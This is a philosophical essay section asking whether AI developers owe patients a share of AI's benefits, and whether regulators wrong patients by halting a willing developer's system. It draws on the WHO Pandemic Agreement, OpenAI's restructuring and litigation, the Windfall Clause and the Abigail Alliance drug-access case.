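The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows how to turn a general promise into a duty that someone can breach. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, analyses the vaccine share by asking who shares what, when and with whom. An agreement on the benefits of AI would have to answer the same questions and also provide a remedy for people who don't receive their share.

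The duty-bearer might be a "participating developer" that signs a contract. Munoz Tellez describes participating manufacturers broadly enough to include universities and government-owned bodies, and an AI agreement would probably need similar breadth to cover state laboratories. AI companies don't need virus samples from foreign governments, as manufacturers do, so the agreement would have to offer them something else. Governments could offer hospital records for training medical systems, or large public contracts. They could also attach conditions to research money, as the Pandemic Agreement asks them to do for publicly funded work on vaccines. A country could also require participation by law, but only from companies it has power over.

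In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for a minimum number of manufacturers to join before countries have to start sharing pathogens. Otherwise countries could hand over their samples when hardly any company had promised them vaccines. A country that gave AI companies its patients' records would run the same risk.

The amount is harder to set. A tenth of a vaccine factory's output will protect the people who receive it, but the same share of an AI company's computing power will cure people only if scientists use it well. Negotiators could instead reserve a share of any drugs a company discovers with its system. Those would be as easy to count as vaccines, but a company that discovered no drugs would owe nothing. A combination might work best, with companies providing computing time and expert help for research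 now and a share of any medicines later.

For vaccines, the trigger is a pandemic emergency, which the Agreement defines as a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and threatening to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Cancer has killed far more people than most epidemics but would never meet this definition. The patient in the delay case would also get nothing unless her disease caused a pandemic. The South Centre objects to limiting benefits to emergencies even for infectious diseases. For AI, a better trigger might be the release of a system above a certain capability, or the approval of a drug that a company found using such a system.

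The manufacturers' contracts are with WHO. If a company kept all its doses, WHO could try to enforce the contract, but a patient who went without would not be a party to it. On the will theory of rights, WHO would have the claim. An AI agreement could do more for patients by letting them complain to a tribunal or by obliging their governments to act for them. Neither would be easy to negotiate, because states are still arguing over how to enforce contracts between companies and WHO.

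None of this would have made the halt a breach. The vaccine share covers only "safe, quality and effective" products, and the WHO text also requires states to strengthen the regulators that approve them. For urgent cases, it calls on states to ensure they can speed up reviews or grant emergency authorisations. An AI agreement on this model would leave the regulator free to stop an unsafe system, but might require her to have enough testers to find out whether a system is safe in three months instead of two years.

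## What AI developers could owe

No treaty yet requires an AI company to give anyone a share of its products. A company might still owe people something because it can help where their governments have failed, because it built its systems from other people's work, because international standards give it responsibilities, or because it made a promise. If one of these grounds gives the patient in the delay case a claim on the developer, the developer owed her something before the regulator stepped in, and opponents of a slowdown have part of the premise their argument was missing.

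Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a long defence of the first two grounds. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so he is arguing for duties that would bind his own employer.) They give five arguments for their central claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology:

1. People have human rights to such things as health care, food and schooling. When a technology is the only way to secure these, or the best feasible way, people who go without have a claim to it.
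2. Anyone who can do enormous good at little cost to herself ought to do it.
3. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a rich country. Nobody chooses where to be born, so lucky people should help to give unlucky ones a fairer chance.
4. Inventors build on a stock of knowledge that countless other people created and still maintain, so they owe something in return.
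5. The world economy runs on rules that people can't opt out of and that often favour rich countries. Those who gain from unjust rules should help to put things right.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the arguments together cover most cases, though no single argument covers them all. The claim applies only to technologies that change many areas of life and that we can expect to do enormous good. They describe their case as *pro tanto*, which means that a person's claim to benefit counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. They accept that an inventor may receive more than other people, but they reject an inventor's right to keep all the benefits.

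### Duties that come from being able to help

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a view of human rights they call institutionalist, in which each state is responsible first for the people within its borders. If it can't or won't meet their needs, the responsibility passes to richer states or whoever else can help. They take this idea from the philosopher David Miller. Waldron's waves of duty could reach a company that controls a useful technology in this way. On unjust economic rules, they cite Miller and the philosopher Henry Shue for the similar view that responsibility extends to those with the power to intervene effectively.

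Suppose a country has six radiologists for twenty million people, although its health ministry has tried for years to train more doctors. A foreign company owns a program that reads scans, and could run it in the country's hospitals at very little cost. The company almost certainly ought to help, and what it should do is fairly clear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that technology sometimes reaches people whom foreign aid and political reform do not, as mobile phones did in many poor countries.

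The developer in the delay case was much further from being able to help. It had a system that researchers might have used, but no laboratory, no drug and no hospital. At most, it could have let researchers use the system, perhaps free of charge, and hoped that some of them chose to work on the patient's disease. A duty that comes from capacity can't go beyond that capacity, so the developer owed her at most to give researchers access.

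Several companies may also have the same capacity, which raises O'Neill's allocation problem again, though with far fewer candidates. On the institutionalist view, the duty moves to those best able to help. But if three companies have comparable systems, someone still has to decide which of them must act, and who determines whether the patient's state has failed badly enough for the duty to move.

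On the alternative view, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call interactionist, human rights give duties directly to everyone, including companies, whether or not a state has failed. But the duties to help are then imperfect, so a company may choose how to carry them out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit this discretion by saying that each party should do its fair share and may have to do more when others refuse to do theirs. If five companies could each provide the same help, each would owe a fifth of it, and if two refused, the other three might have to make up the difference. This gives a rough idea of how much a company owes in total, but not of which patients it has to help.

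It is also unclear who within a company would have the duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "technologists" to mean everyone with real authority over a technology, including its designers, company leaders, investors and policymakers. If the board votes to give the scanning program away and its largest investor blocks the plan, the patients might have a complaint against the company, the investor or both.

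The duty ends once people's basic needs are met. How much a company must spend before then depends on how we measure cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare the cost with the good it would do, so a billion dollars would be a minor cost if it ended a disease that killed millions. They acknowledge that others, such as the philosopher Richard Miller, think the absolute burden on the giver always matters. On his view, a small laboratory close to bankruptcy might owe very little, however much good it could do.

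No court would order a company to supply a hospital abroad just because the company was able to. A legislature could turn the moral duty into a legal one, through a tax or a compulsory licence, but the patient would then be relying on that law rather than on the moral duty. Until such a law exists, she is like the elderly woman in Valentini's example, whom you ought to help across the street but who can't order you to.

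### What developers took from others

A debt is a better starting point for a claim, because we normally know who owes it and why. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two versions of the argument that AI developers owe a debt to the rest of the world.

One version of the argument is that AI developers owe something for the past work they build on. Computers run on a binary logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, and scientists have long accepted that people who draw on common knowledge should add to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that people don't have to pay for benefits they receive passively, such as a neighbour's street concert they hear through the window. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect human knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly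 treats profit sharing as a way to compensate people for the centuries of human work behind training data.

The reply to Nozick seems right as far as it goes, since someone who records the concert and sells the recording is in a different position from someone who overhears it. But most of what an AI system learns from old books came from authors who died long ago, and it isn't obvious why a debt to them should pass to a living patient.

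The other version concerns people who contribute today. Companies need miners to dig up rare earth minerals, teachers to educate their engineers, and taxpayers to fund the universities and power grids they rely on. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments fairly cover everything the companies receive. Following the philosopher John Broome, they hold that even a weak claim should be partly satisfied, so a person who contributed a little should get something.

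This would mean that a company owes only the contributors, and not everyone is a contributor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves raise the cases of young children and remote islanders. They answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to see that everyone benefits. That is a good reason to share the benefits with everyone, but it doesn't show that everyone has a claim to them. If a restaurant has overcharged ten of its forty diners, can't tell which ten, and refunds all forty, the other thirty get money that the restaurant never owed them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fallback is that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common and everyone deserves a return when a company uses them. This would cover the islanders and the children, but many people will find common ownership harder to accept than the conclusion it is supposed to support.

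Even if an AI company owes the patient something for her contribution, that debt has little to do with her illness. A company that paid out eight billion dollars a year in equal shares to everyone alive would send her about one dollar. She could fairly object if it sent her nothing, but she couldn't demand a cure instead, because she contributed no more than her healthy neighbour. Her case is urgent because of her need, but need belongs to the argument from human rights, which limits what she can claim and leaves unsettled who must provide it.

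Governments are the obvious bodies to collect whatever AI developers owe, since they already collect taxes for public services. A patient in a country where a developer pays no tax would depend on other governments to pass some of the money on.

### Sharing what exists and building faster

Opponents of a slowdown object to lost time, so a duty to share the benefits of AI is not enough to support their case. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a claim to benefit from the "invention and use" of advanced technologies, but their historical examples concern inventions that somebody already had. Their arguments give much less support to claims about how soon a company must invent something.

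The argument from debt gives no reason to hurry, because a company incurs the debt by making valuable things out of common knowledge, and one that abandons a project has no gains from it to share. The arguments from luck and from unjust economic rules are about fairness between people, which a new system that reached only rich hospitals would reduce, however early it arrived. The argument from human rights comes closer to giving a reason to hurry. If only a new medicine could save a patient's life, somebody may have a duty to look for one. But on the institutionalist view, companies have this duty because of what they can already do, and it doesn't obviously require them to become more capable by a certain date.

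One form of the second argument does support speed. Act consequentialists think that each of us must do whatever has the best results overall, so if a company can save a million lives by finishing a year earlier, that counts heavily in favour of finishing earlier. But they also have to count the people the system might kill. This is the same argument about the harms of delay that many opponents of a slowdown already make, and it gives no special weight to anyone's rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh know that act consequentialism is controversial, so they also offer the weaker principle about doing great good with little sacrifice to oneself. That principle doesn't apply where the main drawback is danger to other people.

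A defender of rapid AI development could point out that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want technology to be designed and developed, as well as distributed, for everyone's benefit. They favour building new applications for parts of the world that markets have neglected, so a company with one free team of engineers might have to build a tool for diagnosing malaria instead of a better way of placing advertisements. But this duty concerns what the company builds, and the company could meet it at any pace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also say that inventors need a fair return so that innovation continues. That gives governments a reason not to set the company's share too low, but it doesn't give a patient grounds to complain about a two-year halt.

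Sharing the gains from AI may also achieve some of what people expect from developing it faster. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) models how capable AI would have to become before the United States could use AI income to fund a transfer to the public worth 11 percent of national output, roughly the size of a basic income. He divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that still need people, holds that division fixed, and asks how much more productive AI would have to make the automated tasks.

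The answer depends heavily on the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership. With other things equal, the required productivity is proportional to

(size of the transfer ÷ share captured)^0.66

so doubling the share captured lowers the requirement by about 37 percent. If the public captures roughly 15 percent, AI must make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they were with earlier automation. If it captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. Full nationalisation would lower the figure further, but each extra point of public capture would achieve less than the one before it.

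Nayebi presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and the model leaves out any new jobs that AI might create. The model also concerns money, and payments to households won't cure a disease for which no drug exists. Some of the money could fund research, but the research would still take time. Better sharing can therefore replace a good deal of technical progress for people whom AI would make richer, but much less for people whom it would cure.

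### What international standards ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are the main international standard for what companies owe people. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) explains that states are often the primary duty-bearers under human rights treaties, while the Principles give businesses a responsibility to respect human rights. A company must try to identify the risks its work poses to people's rights, and then prevent or reduce them. Even if its intentions are good, it has to make an informed effort to find out what its technology will do to people.

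Under the Principles, companies are responsible for respecting people's rights, and governments for fulfilling them. A company fails to respect patients' rights if it sells a scanning program without checking whether the program misses tumours in women, but not if it never makes such a program, even if patients die who could have used one. The developer in the delay case therefore did not breach the Principles by supplying nothing to the patient, though it might have breached them if it had released a system it had reason to think dangerous.

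A company has this responsibility towards anyone whose rights its business might affect, and how much it must do depends on how serious the risk is. The Principles are not binding law, so a person whose rights a company has ignored can sue it only if a national law allows it. According to the official commentary on the Principles, a company may also support human rights in other ways, but this does not offset a failure to respect them elsewhere.

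### What OpenAI undertook

A company can also take on a duty by making a promise. OpenAI is the best test, because it made unusually broad promises and people have tried to enforce them. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019, it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more capital and limited what investors could earn. The limit was so high that the nonprofit would start to share in the remaining returns only after profits passed $250 billion, according to court papers in a later lawsuit.

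OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, put the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. He also announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health, including work on cures, and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society against the risks of AI. In a later update, OpenAI said it expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in these and other areas, such as jobs and community programmes.

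A patient might reasonably hope to gain from these large sums, but Taylor gave no deadline for the $25 billion and didn't say how much would go to health. At a billion dollars a year, spending it would take 25 years, though OpenAI describes the first year as a time of rapid growth. The OpenAI Foundation plans to bring AI researchers and disease experts together, starting with a workshop to find promising opportunities, and it will have kept its word even if they choose diseases other than the patient's.

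If you promise to drive your neighbour to hospital, she can release you from the promise. But OpenAI made its promise to humanity, and no individual can release the company from it or claim a particular part of it. This leaves open who can complain if OpenAI abandons its mission.

### Who can enforce a charitable mission

Charity law deals with this problem by giving the job to a public official, who in the United States is usually the state's attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year before issuing a statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had first proposed ending the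 nonprofit's oversight of the business.

OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Under the agreement, the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, meet the attorney general's office regularly, and give 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as changing the for-profit company's mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, but only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement.

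On the interest theory of rights, the duty to "public beneficiaries" might give the patient a claim, because this charity is meant to serve everyone. However, the agreement doesn't specify what any beneficiary must receive, so a director could fully perform the duty while the patient got nothing. On the will theory she has no claim, because the attorney general decides whether to enforce the duty.

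Members of the public can ask the attorney general to act, as a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations did in April 2025 when they petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. It called the result much better than OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Public pressure may have made a difference, but the critics could not themselves compel OpenAI to change its plan.

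Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024, he sued, arguing among other things that the company had broken a charitable trust by turning itself into a closed, for-profit business. OpenAI replied that a donor has no standing, or right to sue, to enforce such a trust.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this reply in January 2026. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out her reasoning and explains who can enforce a charity's purpose in California. Until 1964, only the attorney general could. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. In a 2005 case, a court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) failed to appoint a qualified person to the chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor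 had funded. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue too, both as the person who had set up the alleged trust and because of his special interest in its purpose.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

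The verdict left the January ruling on donors as one trial judge's view, which other courts don't have to follow. So The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* treats the question of whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion into a business as unsettled. Even under the January ruling, the patient would have no standing. She didn't donate to OpenAI or help run it, and the 1964 court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Her interest in a cure is intense, but millions of other patients share it.

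Musk said he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He was trying to enforce those conditions, not the delivery of benefits. If he had won, the court might have changed who owned and ran the company, but nobody would have had a new duty to look for a cure.

### Promises made before the money arrives

OpenAI's foundation depends on the value of its shares and on what its directors choose to fund. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had earlier proposed a more definite commitment in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). An AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that it could earn them only through a fundamental breakthrough that transformed the economy. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people the company's AI had made worse off. *Democratising AI*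 describes the clause as a middle way that companies would adopt voluntarily, partly because taxes might not capture enough of a monopoly's windfall.

Seeking the promise early is clever because a company that hasn't yet made large profits can pledge a share of them fairly cheaply, and may do so to show that it means well. Its owners will have much more to lose once the money has arrived. If the promise is a binding contract, it also gives the company a duty that specifies how much it owes and what triggers the obligation, as the Pandemic Agreement would for vaccines.

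But the company owes money under the clause only if it earns a windfall, so if a regulator halts its system and the windfall never comes, it has broken no promise. The people the fund would have helped have lost a chance at money, as they would have if the company had failed for any other reason. The patient would also face the same difficulty as with OpenAI's foundation, since she can't tell from a promise to benefit humanity what she will get. A trust that paid equal shares to everyone alive would solve that problem, but it would again pay the sick no more than the healthy.

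*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises a 2025 report they wrote with five colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The report considers how companies and governments could spread AI's benefits between countries by sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the profits. The aims include economic development and more technological independence for poorer countries, and GovAI notes that the benefits may not spread widely by default.

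AI developers could share money, access to their systems, or the resources to build AI, and each option has different benefits and risks. Money can pay for a patient's treatment without giving anyone a dangerous system. Access would do more for researchers who want to study her disease, but each new group of users also creates another opportunity for theft or careless use. Sharing the resources to build AI could make a poorer country less dependent on foreign companies, but it would also increase the number of places where someone might build a dangerous system. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) therefore try to balance access with safety in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*. A government worried about a new system could still require its developer to share profits or older, thoroughly tested systems.

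### A duty to share and a permission to endanger

Even if the developer in the delay case owed the patient something, because it could help, was in her debt or had promised, that duty would not by itself permit the developer to endanger other people to fulfil it. Your promise to drive your neighbour to hospital doesn't permit you to drive along the pavement. In Hohfeld's terms, the promise gives her a claim against you but doesn't change the pedestrians' claims against you. If the pavement is the only way through, you may have to break your promise.

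Opponents of a slowdown could answer that we let ambulances run red lights, which endangers other people for a patient's sake. But public rules limit when and how ambulances may do this, and the people who bear the small extra risk may need an ambulance themselves one day. A neighbour rushing the same patient to hospital can't claim the exemption just because he promised to get her there. A developer might deserve a similar exemption if the risk were small enough and the likely benefit large enough. It would still have to argue that the risk is acceptable, and its duty to the patient is only one consideration in that argument.

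Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that urgent need can override some rights. If a company controls the only medicine that can stop an epidemic, patients' needs may override its right to keep the medicine to itself. In that case, the loss falls on the company, which has the duty to help. But a dangerous AI system would mostly threaten bystanders, many of them as poor and sick as the patients. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that some knowledge with both good and harmful uses should not circulate freely, and suggest that its owners provide the benefits in safer ways, such as through services. They list exposure to risk as a possible further reason why technology companies owe people something. If that is right, building a riskier system would increase what a company owes the public.

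OpenAI's undertakings are consistent with this view. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a system's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the developer in the delay case had made the same promises, its committee could have ordered the two-year halt without breaking the company's promise to benefit humanity.

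## Whether regulators wrong patients by blocking a willing developer

The patient in the delay case could stop looking for somebody who owed her a cure and ask only that the regulator not block a company that wanted to release a system researchers might have used to help her. This is one of the five things a right to AI's benefits could mean. It avoids the allocation problem because only the regulator could have the duty not to block the release.

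If no one in particular has a duty to provide the benefits of AI, it is unclear who wrongs patients when those benefits are delayed. Opponents of a slowdown have no better answer than that regulators wrong patients by blocking a willing developer. This answer also suits people who distrust government, since someone who thinks that companies owe strangers nothing can still think that governments owe strangers non-interference.

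Patients can identify the regulator who blocked a willing developer, but that doesn't show that the regulator wronged them. A park keeper who locks the gates at dusk is just as easy to identify, and he doesn't wrong the people who wanted an evening walk. Patients have to show that blocking the developer is more like stopping a rescue than like locking a park.

### The surgeon and the scientist

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on someone who will otherwise die. Readers discussing the paper online argued about a different case, in which a man stops a surgeon from saving your life by holding a gun to her head. One reader said that the man has harmed you, and that a government harms patients in the same way when it delays medical breakthroughs by forcing AI companies to pause.

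A second reader agreed about the surgeon but thought a pause was more like forcing a scientist to retire a year before she would have found a cure. That harms the scientist, but the patients who would have benefited can't sue, and hardly anyone would think it right to avenge them. The reader also denied that force makes the difference, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms her patient even though nobody has used force.

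The first reader replied that the deaths matter and the families' ability to sue does not. The second reader conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but still blamed the disease rather than the people who slowed the research.

The surgeon has a particular patient on the table and an operation that will probably work within hours, while the scientist has neither. But we can turn one case into the other by small steps. If someone forces the scientist to retire as she is carrying the finished drug to the ward, she is very like the surgeon. If the drug is only half finished, the patient's complaint is weaker, and if she has only a promising idea, it is weaker still. The delay case is near the weak end of this range, because nobody had yet chosen to work on the patient's disease.

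Still, the comparison with one scientist understates what a halt can do. A ruler who closed every cancer laboratory in his country because he disliked doctors would surely wrong its cancer patients, even though nobody could say which of them the laboratories would have cured. So slowing down research can wrong patients, and a halt that affects thousands of researchers can't be excused just because each of them would probably have failed.

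The ruler also has no good reason for what he does, whereas the regulator in the delay case feared large-scale damage. A commenter in the online discussion also raised this, agreeing that blocking a patient's cure harms her, but only if developing the cure doesn't seriously endanger others. The reader who brought up the surgeon admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

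### Preventing people from being saved

Philosophers who write about killing and letting die have trouble classifying the man with the gun. He does more than stand by while the patient dies of her illness, but he didn't cause the illness.

Jeff McMahan argued in a 1993 article that when someone withdraws aid, it matters who was providing it. Suppose a man holding a climber on a rope lets go because his hands hurt. On McMahan's account he lets the climber die, because he has only stopped giving his own help. A stranger who cuts the rope kills the climber. Similarly, a developer that drops its own project merely stops helping, but a regulator that halts the project can't describe its action this way, because the system was never the regulator's to withdraw. However, the rope was already holding the climber up, while the AI system wasn't yet doing anything for the patient.

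Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a third category, distinct from killing and letting die. The regulator's order fits this category better than the other two if the system would have led to a cure in time.

Putting the order in this category doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Suppose a lifeguard is about to take a speedboat out to a drowning man, and you stop her. If you do it because you hate the man, you wrong him terribly. But suppose she can reach him in time only by driving through a group of swimming children she hasn't noticed. You have still prevented a rescue, and the man drowns, but it is hard to believe that you have wronged him.

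### Dying patients in an American court

American judges have considered a claim very like the patient's. Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of cancer in 2001 at 21. Her father became president of the Abigail Alliance, a group that sought earlier access to experimental drugs for dying patients, as SCOTUSblog's *New limit on rights of the dying heads to Court* recounts. The Alliance wanted patients with no approved treatment left to be able to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of human trials. This phase usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough for further trials. The Alliance said human testing took nearly seven years for the average drug, and many of its members didn't have that long to live.

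The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, rejected the proposal, and the Alliance sued in 2003. The Alliance argued that the Constitution's ban on the government taking anyone's life or liberty without due process of law gave these patients a right to seek the drugs. It also argued that manufacturers had a right to charge what they liked for the drugs, but only as a consequence of the patients' right.

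A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Alliance two to one in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Von Eschenbach* (2006). Judge Judith Rogers wrote the opinion, and Judge Thomas Griffith dissented. The court then reheard the case with ten judges and reversed the result eight to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007). Griffith wrote for the majority, and Rogers dissented.

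The judges had to decide whether the claimed right was "deeply rooted" in American history and tradition. Griffith found that colonies and states had regulated dangerous drugs since 1736, and had regulated them more as they learned more about the risks. The Alliance also relied on older legal doctrines about people in mortal danger, including one against interfering with a rescue. Under this doctrine, someone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving another "aid necessary to his bodily security" is liable for the resulting bodily harm.

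Griffith replied that nobody could call these drugs necessary before testing was complete. Only five percent of cancer drugs that enter human trials win approval. Some experimental drugs are harmful. Pfizer, for example, stopped a trial of a heart drug in more than 15,000 patients because people on the drug were dying at a higher rate than people on a placebo.

Rogers thought the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. If your car is heading towards a cliff, you have to press the brake, even though you can't know beforehand whether the car will stop in time. She cited an 1889 case in which Maryland's highest court said that a husband had no power to keep his wife from surgery for cancer, even if it would bring only temporary relief. She also quoted a leading textbook that extends liability to people who interfere with "the possibility of such aid".

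Rogers seems right here. If you hold back a poor swimmer who was the drowning man's only hope, you can't defend yourself by saying that he would probably have failed, because even a small chance of rescue is worth something to a person who has no other. The odds do affect how much the man lost, and they may help to justify holding the swimmer back if there is some danger to weigh against them.

The government gave a better reply when the Alliance asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* argued that the people who obstructed help in the rescue cases had no possible justification, whereas the FDA restricted drugs that might shorten patients' lives. In one rescue case, a bartender refused to let someone use the telephone to call the police. In another, a police officer kept rescuers away from a drowning child. The Supreme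 Court declined to hear the Alliance's case in January 2008.

The rule allows for justified interference. The full wording that Rogers quoted applies to someone who prevents aid "without a privilege to do so", and a privilege, in Hohfeld's vocabulary, is a liberty. So even the legal doctrine that best supports the patient doesn't imply that everyone who prevents a rescue wrongs the person in danger. Anyone who claims that a regulator wronged a patient still has to show that the regulator wasn't free to block the developer.

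The judges disagreed about who should have to show this. The majority treated the patients' claim as an ordinary objection to a regulation, so the FDA needed only a rational basis for its policy. Protecting patients from unsafe drugs met that standard. Rogers wanted to settle first whether people had a right to try to save their own lives, and then ask whether the government could justify restricting it. She would have sent the case back to a lower court and made the FDA prove it had a compelling reason.

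### A right to try

Griffith asked in passing whether the Alliance's argument would let patients force drug companies to supply them. Rogers answered that the Alliance wanted no treatment or subsidy from the government and asked it only to "step aside". The patient in the delay case can give the same answer. What later happened to the Alliance's cause suggests how much such a right is worth.

The majority had stressed that the Alliance could still take its arguments to Congress, and the Right to Try Act of 2018 gave dying patients roughly what the Alliance had wanted from the courts. Under the Act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial doesn't need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has passed the first phase of testing, as long as the manufacturer agrees to supply it.

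Even before the Act, the FDA did not often refuse such patients. The Department of Justice cited a 2003 report to Congress in which the FDA said that it approved most requests to treat a single patient with an experimental drug. The FDA was therefore probably not the main obstacle for patients who applied. But that record leaves out patients who never applied because the manufacturer had already declined. The Alliance blamed the FDA for some of those refusals too, because the agency let companies recover their costs but not make a profit, so many had little reason to take part.

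The Right to Try Act requires manufacturers to tell the FDA each year how many doses they supplied, how many patients they treated, and what serious side effects they know of. The FDA publishes a summary. These figures also leave out patients who asked for a drug but did not receive one. If the numbers are low, companies may have been unwilling to supply drugs, or doctors may have preferred to keep applying through the FDA. High numbers would show that patients used the Act, but not that the drugs helped them.

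In the delay case, the company was willing to release the AI system and the regulator was the obstacle. A right against obstruction would therefore have done more to get the system released than the Act did for many patients. But it would not have done much more for this patient, because laboratories and drug companies could still have declined to work on her disease without obstructing anyone.

### When the supplier is not free to supply

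The lifeguard example suggests why the regulator may not have wronged the patient even if its order did cost her a chance of a cure. The argument has four steps:

1. A patient has a claim that others not stop a willing supplier from helping her.
2. This claim covers only help that the supplier is at liberty to give.
3. A supplier who would wrongfully endanger other people by helping her is not at liberty to help her in that way.
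4. So someone who stops such a supplier in order to protect those people does not violate the patient's claim.

The second step is crucial, and another surgeon's case shows why it is plausible. This surgeon is about to save a woman's life with a kidney he means to cut out of an unwilling man in the next bed. The police burst in and hold the surgeon at gunpoint, and the woman dies. This case has everything that made the first surgeon's case so disturbing, namely a known patient, an operation that would have worked, and armed men who prevented it. Yet the police don't wrong her, because if she had a claim against their interference, they would have had a duty to her to let the surgeon take the man's kidney.

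As it stands, though, the second step is too broad. Suppose a surgeon's contract with a private clinic forbids her to operate anywhere else, and she decides to break it to save a dying stranger. A passer-by who locks her out of the operating theatre can't justify this to the stranger by citing the contract. Some people will say that the emergency released her from it, but even if she did wrong the clinic, that seems to be a matter between her and the clinic. The step works only when the supplier has a duty not to endanger other people and whoever stops her is acting to protect them. A regulator who halts an AI system because it is dangerous meets this condition, but one who halts it to protect a rival company does not, even if the developer has broken some rule.

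The regulator also can't justify a halt by citing its own order. Once the halt is in force, the developer is legally forbidden to release the system and in that sense has no liberty to supply anyone. If that were enough, any halt would be justified simply because it had been issued, and the patient's claim would be as empty as Melanie's claim that Luke not punch her. The test is whether the developer would have been free to release the system without the order. To show that it would not have been, the regulator has to point to the danger.

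The question is harder when nobody is sure how great the danger is. Suppose a police officer has a credible warning that there is a bomb in an ambulance, and stops the ambulance outside a crowded station. There is no bomb, and the patient inside dies during the search. Some philosophers would say that, given the evidence, nobody was free to drive the ambulance into the crowd, so the officer did not violate the patient's claim. Others would say that the driver was free to go on because there was no bomb. On their view the officer did violate the claim, though he couldn't have known it and can't be blamed, and the patient's family may be entitled to compensation.

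The regulator in the delay case could be in the officer's position if two years of tests showed that the system was harmless. On either view, it had to carry out the tests promptly, just as the officer had to search the ambulance at once. How large a risk must be before it is wrong to impose it on others depends on the basis of safety duties in general. A defender of the patient can accept all four steps and still argue that this system's risk was too small to make imposing it wrong.

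### Whose risk it is

This argument changes the comparison between AI and experimental drugs. An experimental drug mainly endangers the person who takes it. She has a claim that the manufacturer not expose her to serious danger, but she can waive it by agreeing to take the drug. The manufacturer then does not wrong her by supplying it. The Alliance likewise derived the manufacturers' right to sell from the patients' right to buy.

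So the FDA can't easily justify its rules by saying the supplier wasn't at liberty to supply. It can say it is protecting patients from themselves, which Rogers called "a dangerous brand of paternalism". More plausibly, it can say that patients can't give informed consent when nobody yet knows what a drug does, and that quacks can easily exploit dying people.

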